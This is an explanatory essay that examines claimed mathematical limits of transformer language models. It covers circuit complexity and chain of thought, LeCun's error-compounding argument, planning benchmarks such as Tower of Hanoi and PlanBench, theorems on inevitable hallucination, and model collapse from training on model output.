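In a single pass, the model can combine neighboring instructions, since it has too few layers to go through a long list one at a time. The first two instructions amount to one rearrangement, the next two to another, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 1,024 instructions take 10 rounds and about a million take 20. If a round took four layers, an 80-layer model with the right weights could handle a million instructions. The number of rounds grows with the list, so for any fixed number of layers this method fails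 once the list is long enough.

There may be no better method. David Barrington proved in 1989 that composing permutations of five objects is complete for NC¹, a result *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) mentions in discussing transformers. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length. It contains TC⁰, and "complete" means that a TC⁰ method for the five books would give one for every problem in NC¹. So if the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem in one pass at every length. With only four books, TC⁰ circuits are enough.

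As of November 2026, nobody seems to have proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls strong lower bounds against general TC⁰ circuits a central open problem, and *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (November 2026) still treats the separation as hypothetical. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow does not list it in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) among the results from OpenAI's large October release of AI proofs. In November, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. According to Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, this does not provide a technique for separating the traditional classes.

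Most theorists expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, but such expectations can be wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely used assumption that a standard NP-complete logic problem takes exponential time. He then briefly lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent.

### Writing down the intermediate results

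Chain of thought makes the book problem easy. The model writes down the new order after each instruction, so each step requires only the last order and the next instruction. There are 120 possible orders and 120 possible rearrangements, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every case, however long the list is. Because the model runs again for each token it writes, its total depth grows with the number of tokens. In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained small transformers on composing permutations and found that intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in models with few layers.

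Guhao Feng and colleagues had proved in 2023 that, unless TC⁰ = NC¹, transformers of fixed depth and polynomial size cannot evaluate all arithmetic expressions directly, whereas a transformer of constant size can do so with chain of thought. Li's group and Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how the class of solvable problems grows with the number of steps:

| Steps written before the answer, for input length n | What transformers can compute |
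|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need a working memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Includes the five-book problem |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that any computer program can compute |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* explains that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer, by recording the machine's state and memory contents in the tokens it writes. The transformer can therefore use polynomially many tokens to solve any problem in P, the class of problems that a Turing machine solves in polynomially many steps. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run each pass of the transformer in polynomial time, so polynomially many passes cannot solve a problem outside P.

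*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of chain-of-thought steps allows transformers to solve problems they could not solve before, so no fixed limit on steps is enough for every problem. Theorists have also proved lower bounds for particular problems. With hard attention, for example, the number of steps needed to compute parity grows in proportion to the length of the string, essentially because each written token can depend on only a limited number of digits.

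The theorems about chain of thought are also about expressivity, so training may not find the weights they describe. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites a theorem by Kraus and colleagues about learners that train on short inputs and have to handle longer ones. With a finite set of tokens and standard ways of marking positions, everything a transformer can learn in this sense is in TC⁰, even with chain of thought. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, such a learner would make mistakes on some long lists of book instructions. But the theorem is about an idealized learner that has to succeed at every length, so it doesn't imply a real model will fail at the lengths people care about.

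### Combining two facts

In 2024 Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou proved a limit without relying on any unproved assumption. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* gives a small example of the kind of task they studied. A text states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on April 15, 1771. The model has to give the birth date of Frédéric's father, which means applying one function (father of) and then another (birth date of).

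The theorem concerns a single-layer transformer. Its heads all collect information at once, before the model has identified the father, so what they pass on has to be useful for every possible father. If there are n people and n possible dates, a complete table of birth dates takes about n log₂ n bits. If each of H heads passes on d numbers and a scaling factor, at p bits each, the layer passes on only H(d + 1)p bits. When this is less than n log₂ n, the layer must answer some questions wrongly. With 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, it passes on about 198,000 bits, so the theorem applies only to tables of more than about 14,000 people.

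Modern models have dozens of layers, and a second layer can look up the birth date after the first has found the father. In December 2024, Lijie Chen, Peng and Hongxun Wu extended the limit to any fixed number of layers. They proved that an L-layer transformer can compose a certain sequence of L functions only if its width grows as a power of the input length, while one more layer makes the task far easier. They also proved that chain of thought can make a task exponentially easier, so their paper hardly supports a claim that models with chain of thought cannot combine facts.

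### "Faith and Fate" and its reception

The experiments people most often cited alongside these theorems come from *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues. Their tests, which Quanta Magazine describes, included multiplication and versions of a well-known logic puzzle about who lives in which house and owns which pet. These are GPT-4's scores from early 2023:

| Task | Correct answers |
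|---|---|
| Multiplying two three-digit numbers | 59% |
| Multiplying two four-digit numbers | 4% |
| Puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house | 100% |
| Puzzle with four houses and four attributes | 10% |
| Puzzle with five houses and five attributes | 0% |

Dziri's team also trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication examples. It did very well on new problems of the sizes it had seen, but got only 2 percent right when the first number had four digits and the second had three, a combination missing from its training data. Training it on written-out steps did not fix its failures on larger problems. The team concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data, and argued that errors accumulate over long calculations.

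The scores fairly described those models, but the complexity theorems do not explain them. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not rule out a transformer doing it in a single pass. GPT-3's results look like a failure of learning and generalization, which better training might correct. Quanta itself reported one such improvement, in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained a model to add numbers of up to 20 digits and gave it extra information about each digit's position. It then added 100-digit numbers with 98 percent accuracy, compared with about 3 percent without that information.

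Quanta's January 2025 article combined the theorems and the experiments into one story about a "hard limit". In it, Haotian Ye, one of Feng's coauthors, explained that chain of thought lets transformers solve harder classes of problems, but cautioned that real models might not reach that potential. Yet the article concluded that some compositional problems "will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs" and that chain of thought merely allows "more sophisticated pattern matching."

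The first claim is true of a model with a fixed size and a fixed amount of time, but also of any other finite machine and of a person. Peng explained that larger models can solve harder problems, but that there will always be still larger problems they cannot solve. The claim about pattern matching does not follow from any of the theorems, because they set limits on the functions a transformer can compute and do not distinguish pattern matching from reasoning. Guerzhoy notes that intuitions about what language models can represent often come from comparing them with much simpler models, such as those that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Such a model cannot add two arbitrary numbers, but this limit does not apply to transformers.

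### Reasoning in 2026

By the time the article appeared, developers had begun training models to write long chains of thought before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens, so the theorems about a single pass do not apply to this work.

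One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, and the proof checker Lean has verified a version of the proof. The conjecture is about puzzles where each variable takes one of a fixed set of values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It says that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints from those in which every assignment satisfies almost none. Theorists had worked on this question for more than twenty years.

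Another manuscript helps to answer the charge of pattern matching. It concerns how many colors are needed to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower bound from four to five by finding a network of 1,581 points that needs more than four colors. OpenAI's model raised it to six by proving that any valid coloring with five colors would imply the existence of another with a special regularity, and then that no such regular coloring exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that the model searched for a bigger network, but found that its approach was entirely different.

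Publicly available models also contribute. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published the first deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. Aaronson quotes them as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas and that they then verified and simplified the work. By then Quanta Magazine was running *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, which reported the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP on December 3.

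*Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) points out that OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it attempted. But those were major open problems, so failing at most of them is weak evidence that a system cannot reason. Anyone who says that language models do not really reason now needs a definition of reasoning that excludes finding new proofs of this difficulty, and the theorems about transformers do not provide one.

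## Compounding errors and the claim that language models cannot plan

Chain of thought lets a transformer do more computation by writing more tokens, but each extra token is another chance to make a mistake. In 2023 Yann LeCun argued that this dooms language models, because the chance of a fully correct answer shrinks exponentially with its length. The algebra is correct, but it applies only if mistakes are permanent, and current models can often correct theirs. Two related arguments, that language models cannot plan and that they do too little computation per token, are also weaker when a model can write at length, use tools or have its work checked.

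### LeCun's formula

Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, independently of the other tokens. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.01 and n is 1,000, this is about 0.00004, or 1 in 23,000. LeCun accepted that training can lower e, but thought that only a major redesign would remove the problem. According to Brown University (2026), he still saw language models as essentially a dead end in April 2026.

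The formula needs four premises:

- Errors are independent. LeCun's slide, as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, states this one openly.
- The error rate is the same throughout the answer.
- The model never recovers from an error.
- There is one acceptable path, or at least any departure from the acceptable paths is fatal.

LeCun's wording allows for many correct answers, so a harmless change of phrasing doesn't count as an error. But both ways of defining an error cause problems. If e is the rate of ordinary slips, researchers can measure it, but the model may correct a slip later. If e covers only errors that the model will never correct, the third premise is true by definition, but there is no reason to think that e is constant or anywhere near 1 percent.

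If a model can repair its errors, the probability that its argument is correct need not fall toward zero as the argument gets longer. Suppose a correct argument goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, and the model repairs a wrong one with probability 0.1 at each step. The probability that the argument is correct then approaches 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91 percent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, therefore treats the choice between the two formulas as an empirical question. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* made the same point about chain of thought, where a model can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with a right one.

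OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 each took roughly a million tokens or more. To have even a 10 percent chance of getting through a million tokens without a fatal error, a model must average fewer than one such error per 400,000 tokens. LeCun's formula is consistent with an error rate e that low, but at that rate it gives little reason to expect long answers to fail.

### When errors cause more errors

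Dropping a premise can also make things worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning, even the best model in this test, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

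The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of a model's earlier answers to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100, and using a larger model did not eliminate this effect. So errors were not independent and their rate was not constant, both of which made long tasks harder than LeCun's formula implies.

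Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. A separate test measured the most numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered directly managed no more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent and permanent, its error rate would be about 1 in 10,000 per number added.

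Sinha and colleagues also point out that, by the same formula, a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks a model can complete. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent increases the number of steps a model can complete half the time from 69 to 693.

### The Tower of Hanoi

LeCun's formula best fits tasks in which every step has to be right and nothing checks the work, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number.

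In "The Illusion of Thinking" (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles at increasing sizes. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to near zero on larger ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The paper reports an experiment on a few models from early 2025 and does not prove a theorem, though many people read it as proof that the models do not really reason.

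A fixed error rate would produce much the same collapse:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error, at 1% per move | At 0.1% per move | At 0.1% per vote, with a winning margin of three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | over 99.99% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | over 99.99% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically zero | practically zero | 99.9% |

Sinha and colleagues read Apple's result as a failure to carry out a plan that the models had followed correctly for many moves. Failed execution can't be the whole explanation, because one model that could solve the five-disk tower failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Alex Lawsen correctly replied that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, which is a serious flaw in Apple's test. He also objected that the largest towers needed more output than the models could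 produce. That is fair for 15 disks, but ten disks need only about a thousand moves, which fit easily. Lawsen's most useful observation was that models could write a short program to print all the moves.

The last column of the table uses a method from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). They split the 20-disk puzzle into single moves and made a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each one. The model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong.

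If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, the right answer wins by a margin of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If each vote is correct with probability 0.999 and an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, about one step in a billion fails. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

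Voting also assumes independence, in this case that repeated calls do not make the same mistake. This was only roughly true. Without the strict filter, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds. The results are strong evidence that errors need not accumulate, but they are no evidence that the model could have found the plan itself, because it was given the strategy.

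### Half-lives and longer tasks

Puzzles are unusual in having such uniform steps. To test AI agents on more realistic work, the nonprofit METR gives them tasks, mostly in software, and records how long human experts take to do the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

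Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that an exponential curve like LeCun's fits METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. The curve assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time should then be 32 percent of the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25 percent. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts.

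In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, because a more flexible curve showed a declining rate for every model. But Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that such a curve cannot establish that the rate declines within a task either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's half-life is 10 minutes on half of the tasks of each length and 100 minutes on the rest. It succeeds at 25 percent of 100-minute tasks and 12.5 percent of 200-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 25 percent success at 100 minutes would imply only about 6 percent at 200 minutes. The failure rate therefore seems to decline, although it is constant within every task.

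Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin toss, six runs would all agree only 3 percent of the time. So no single e describes the agent across these tasks. Zhao used agreement between runs to estimate how the failure rate changes during a task, and the estimates for five models in METR's older data count against a declining rate. The method relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, so whether the rate declines is still an open question.

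*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing METR's November update, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The horizon is now about 40 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes. Even if the probability of success fell exactly exponentially with task length, the error rate per step would have dropped about fortyfold in under two years.

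These lengths are approximate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, though the doubling time barely changed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). That failure looks like weak judgment rather than an accumulation of small errors.

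### Errors that begin in training

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, think LeCun's argument misses the deeper problem that training might fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor in the first place. His argument assumes a model that is nearly always right about the next token and makes mistakes only while generating. A program that checks the output and backtracks could correct such a model's mistakes.

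Their example is a graph in which several separate paths lead out from a starting point, and one of them ends at a goal. The model receives a list of the links and has to write out the path to the goal. The only hard step is choosing the right path at the start. One easy solution is to trace the links backward from the goal, since only one route leads back to the start.

In standard training, however, the model sees the correct earlier part of each answer while it learns to predict the next token. Once it has seen the first step, it can find every later one by looking up the single onward link. It learns this shortcut but gets little help in learning the first step, so it ends up guessing there. With five paths, its error rate is 80 percent at the first step and close to zero at the later ones, not a constant e. Transformers and the rival architecture Mamba both failed in this way on new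 graphs of the same kind. Training them to predict several future tokens at once, without seeing the earlier part of the answer, fixed the problem in some settings.

This is a limit on learnability, since suitable weights exist. It is also narrower than the claim that language models cannot plan. A model guessing among five paths would soon find the right one if a checker rejected wrong endings, though guessing would become impractical with ten such choices in a row. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own complete answers and so doesn't show it the correct first step in advance.

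### Planning with and without a checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. Part of their reasoning was that a model uses the same amount of computation for each token however hard the problem is, while planning can require a long search. This limit applies to a single token, and the theorems about chain of thought show that a model can compute much more over many tokens.

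His stronger evidence came from experiments with PlanBench, his group's benchmark, which includes problems about rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about 35 percent of them, and under 5 percent when the researchers disguised the same problems with misleading words. A conventional planning program's results don't depend on what the actions are called, so the drop suggested that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview scored 98 percent on the ordinary version and 53 percent on the disguised one, but only 24 percent on larger problems that took at least 20 moves. A year later, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found GPT-5 competitive with LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on standard planning problems. Disguising the problems still lowered GPT-5's performance, though by less than it had for earlier models.

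Kambhampati also proposed a remedy, in which the model suggests a plan, a reliable program checks it, and the model tries again using the errors the program finds. With up to 15 rounds, GPT-4's score on the block-stacking problems rose to 82 percent. The proposal has held up better than the claim that models can't plan alone. Running tests on AI-written code and checking AI proofs in Lean follow the same pattern.

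### "Hallucination Stations"

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka turned the point about computation per token into a formal argument in "Hallucination Stations" (2025). A transformer that reads N tokens performs on the order of N²d operations, where d is the number of values it keeps for each token. They argue that if the prompt sets a task that needs more operations than that, neither the model nor an agent built on it can carry out the task correctly.

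This is right for a single pass. A 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns implies that for any such time budget, some problems need more time. But one of the Sikkas' examples, matrix multiplication, doesn't exceed the budget if the matrices are in the prompt. Multiplying two 100 by 100 matrices by the standard method takes a million multiplications. The prompt contains at least 20,000 numbers, so N² is at least 400 million.

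More importantly, the compute budget covers one pass, and a model makes a new pass for each token it writes. The Sikkas reply that reasoning models have far too few tokens for many tasks, and that a single step may be too hard. Some tasks do need more tokens than a model has, but that depends on the token limit rather than on any theorem. The point about single steps fails in principle, because a model can break any computation into steps small enough for one pass.

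The argument loses most of its remaining force when a model can use tools. The model can write a few lines of code to multiply the matrices, and an ordinary processor then does the arithmetic. The Sikkas mention composite systems as a way around the limits. Tasks that need exponentially many steps remain out of reach, but they are also out of reach for computers without language models. Another of their examples, confirming that a delivery route is the shortest possible, is believed to be hard in the worst case for any computer.

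## Proofs that language models must hallucinate or cannot improve themselves

The Sikkas used "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a task that needs too much computation. More often, the word means a false statement that a language model presents as true, such as an invented court case. Several theorems since 2023 are about whether developers can eliminate such statements, and others are about whether a model can improve by training on its own output. Popular accounts have treated both kinds as proofs of impossibility, sometimes after the researchers had explicitly denied that they were.

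### A wrong answer for every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as any program that gives an answer to every prompt. A function f gives the only correct answer to each prompt, and a model hallucinates if, however long it trains, it disagrees with f somewhere. Their proof uses diagonalization, the method behind Turing's theorem about which programs stop and, through it, behind some recent proofs about AI safety:

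1. List all prompts. Also list all the models in some class that a program can enumerate, such as those that run in polynomial time, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model.
2. Give prompt 1 to model 1, prompt 2 to model 2 and so on.
3. Define the correct answer to each prompt as something other than the answer that came back.

If the answers are numbers, adding 1 is enough:

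| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| "Correct" answer | 5 | 10 | 6 |

A program can follow these steps, so f is computable. Every model on the list gets at least one prompt wrong. In a second version, the correct answer to prompt i is one that none of the first i models gave. Model 5, for example, is wrong about prompt 5 and every later prompt.

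But the values of f are correct only because the proof defines them that way after the models have answered. They have nothing to do with chemistry or history. Since f is computable, some program outside the list gets all of it right, so the theorem doesn't provide a question that every system gets wrong. It shows only that each system gets some such function wrong, which is true of any computable system, including a pocket calculator, a database and, if human thought is computable, a person.

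The theorem also doesn't establish how often a model is wrong in use. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) infer from the infinite number of errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional." But an infinite set can be sparse. Infinitely many numbers are squares, but only 1,000 of the first million are. (Their proof that the errors are infinite also has a slip. It matches prompt k with model k mod (k + 1), which is always model k, so it guarantees only one error per model.) The two claims in the title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) are compatible because, for any fixed distribution of prompts, a finite set of prompts accounts for all but a tiny share of use, and a big enough table could store the answers to that set.

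Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because their formal world is part of it. This conclusion depends on an unusual definition that counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f has some other answer, although they accept elsewhere that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also exempt models that use search engines or databases, which can supply information about f beyond the training examples. But the exemption can't cover a model with a fixed database, because such a model is just another program and the same construction applies to it. Databases help in practice because real facts, such as those of geography, are not chosen to contradict them.

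A later impossibility theorem has a similar problem with definitions. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) treats the parts of a model as bidders competing to shape the answer. When they compete over a fact they all hold, the model can't combine their reports without giving up something desirable, such as truthfulness or the best available answer. The paper defines hallucination as confidence beyond what the parts supplied, so a model can hallucinate while answering correctly. Karpowicz denies that the theorem proves every model or every query must fail.

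### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a result about how often models hallucinate. Their theorem concerns calibrated models and arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when she gives a 30 percent chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often, on average, in the kind of text it trained on.

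Suppose the training data contain a million documents that each mention one such fact, and 200,000 of these facts appear in only one document. A document removed at random would have a 20 percent chance of mentioning a fact missing from the rest. So the next document of the same kind has about a 20 percent chance of mentioning a fact that is not in the training data. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20 percent of its probability to statements that are not in the training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of the 20 percent goes to falsehoods.

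More exactly, if unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true, then with 99 percent probability

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of documents. With a million possible falsehoods for each fact, the bound for a perfectly calibrated model is 20 − 0.03 − 0.7, or about 19.3 percent. For birthdays the bound is vacuous, because each person has only 364 wrong dates, and 300/364 is already 82 percent.

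Kalai and Vempala warned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, since later training can reduce it, though it makes the model less well calibrated. Their theorem also gives no reason to expect a model to get arithmetic wrong or invent journal articles, because arithmetic follows rules and most real articles appear in the training data many times.

Their framework has no independent notion of truth either. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a fact, in this framework, is a statement that can occur in the source of the training text. A true statement produced by a model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as a hallucination if it is absent from Wikipedia.

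### Models that can abstain

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know." The paper uses a model's probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, and proves that a calibrated model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate in this sorting. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. The new theorem replaces the troublesome 300/364 in the earlier bound with 2/364. If 20 percent of 100 million training examples are birthdays seen only once, a calibrated model must err at least about 18 percent of the time.

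This limit applies to base models, which have had only the first phase of training and tend to be calibrated. As a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable, Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a table of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, but it is far less useful than a chatbot, so the example does not establish how many questions a broadly useful model would have to decline to avoid ever making anything up.

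They argue that hallucinations persist after further training partly because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 75 percent.

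OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51.

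Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models on SimpleQA (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and told them how they would be scored. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, all four had negative scores, so more than a quarter of the answers each model gave were wrong. With a nine-point penalty, more than a tenth were wrong. Scores improved when the models answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president, so these are not error rates for everyday use.

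OpenAI's post lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, on the grounds that models can abstain. Yet heise online's *OpenAI Paper* reported that, according to the post, hallucinations cannot be avoided. Illinois Tech's library page *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* said "we now know" they are inevitable, citing the 2025 paper and a news story headlined "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws."

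The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI does write that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, since some questions are unanswerable, and that the first phase of training leads to errors about rare facts. But neither point implies that a model has to answer when it doesn't know. The library's practical advice to check what a model writes is still sound.

### Model collapse

Language models now write some of the text on the web, and developers train new models on web text. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which each model trains only on the output of the previous one. They called the result model collapse.

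Suppose one word in a thousand of the original text is "heron", and the next model learns word frequencies from a sample of 1,000 words. The sample has a 37 percent chance of missing the word entirely. A model that copies the sample's frequencies exactly then gives "heron" a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it again. Words keep disappearing this way until only one is left. Shumailov and colleagues also proved a version for bell curves. If each generation estimates the mean and variance from a finite sample of the previous generation's output, the variance shrinks to zero, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

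In the word example, the speed depends on the sample size N. The chance that two randomly drawn words differ falls on average by a fraction 1/N each generation. It halves after about 693 generations if N is 1,000, and after about 693 million if N is a billion. Real networks can degrade much faster because they don't copy frequencies exactly. A small language model in Shumailov's experiments got noticeably worse within a few generations, but the damage was minor when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in the training set.

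Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues changed one assumption in 2024. In their setup, each generation's output is added to the existing data, including the original real data, instead of replacing it. They proved that the error in linear regression then stays bounded. Estimating an average shows why. Suppose sampling gives each new batch of data a random error with variance v. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after t generations the variance is tv. If the batches accumulate, the newest is only 1/t of the data, so it shifts the estimate by 1/t of its error and adds only v/t² to the variance. The total is

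v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < vπ²/6 ≈ 1.64v,

however many generations there are. After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the variance by 100. Small language models trained on children's stories followed the same pattern, with test loss rising under replacement but not under accumulation. Developers can keep their older text, so accumulation is closer to their situation.

### The 2026 theorem about self-improvement

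Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* discusses a blog post, "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!", about Hector Zenil's paper *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) have since revised the paper as *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*.

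In the version from February 2026, generation t + 1 learns from the mixture

αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ,

where P is the true distribution, Qₜ is the current model's output and αₜ is the share of fresh signal from outside. If αₜ stays above some fixed minimum and the model can represent any distribution, the model converges to P. With a constant share of 10 percent, for example, ten generations remove 65 percent of the initial gap. The collapse theorems require αₜ to shrink toward zero, so that too little correction remains to offset each generation's random errors. Zenil wrote that the results do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse, a qualification the blog post omitted.

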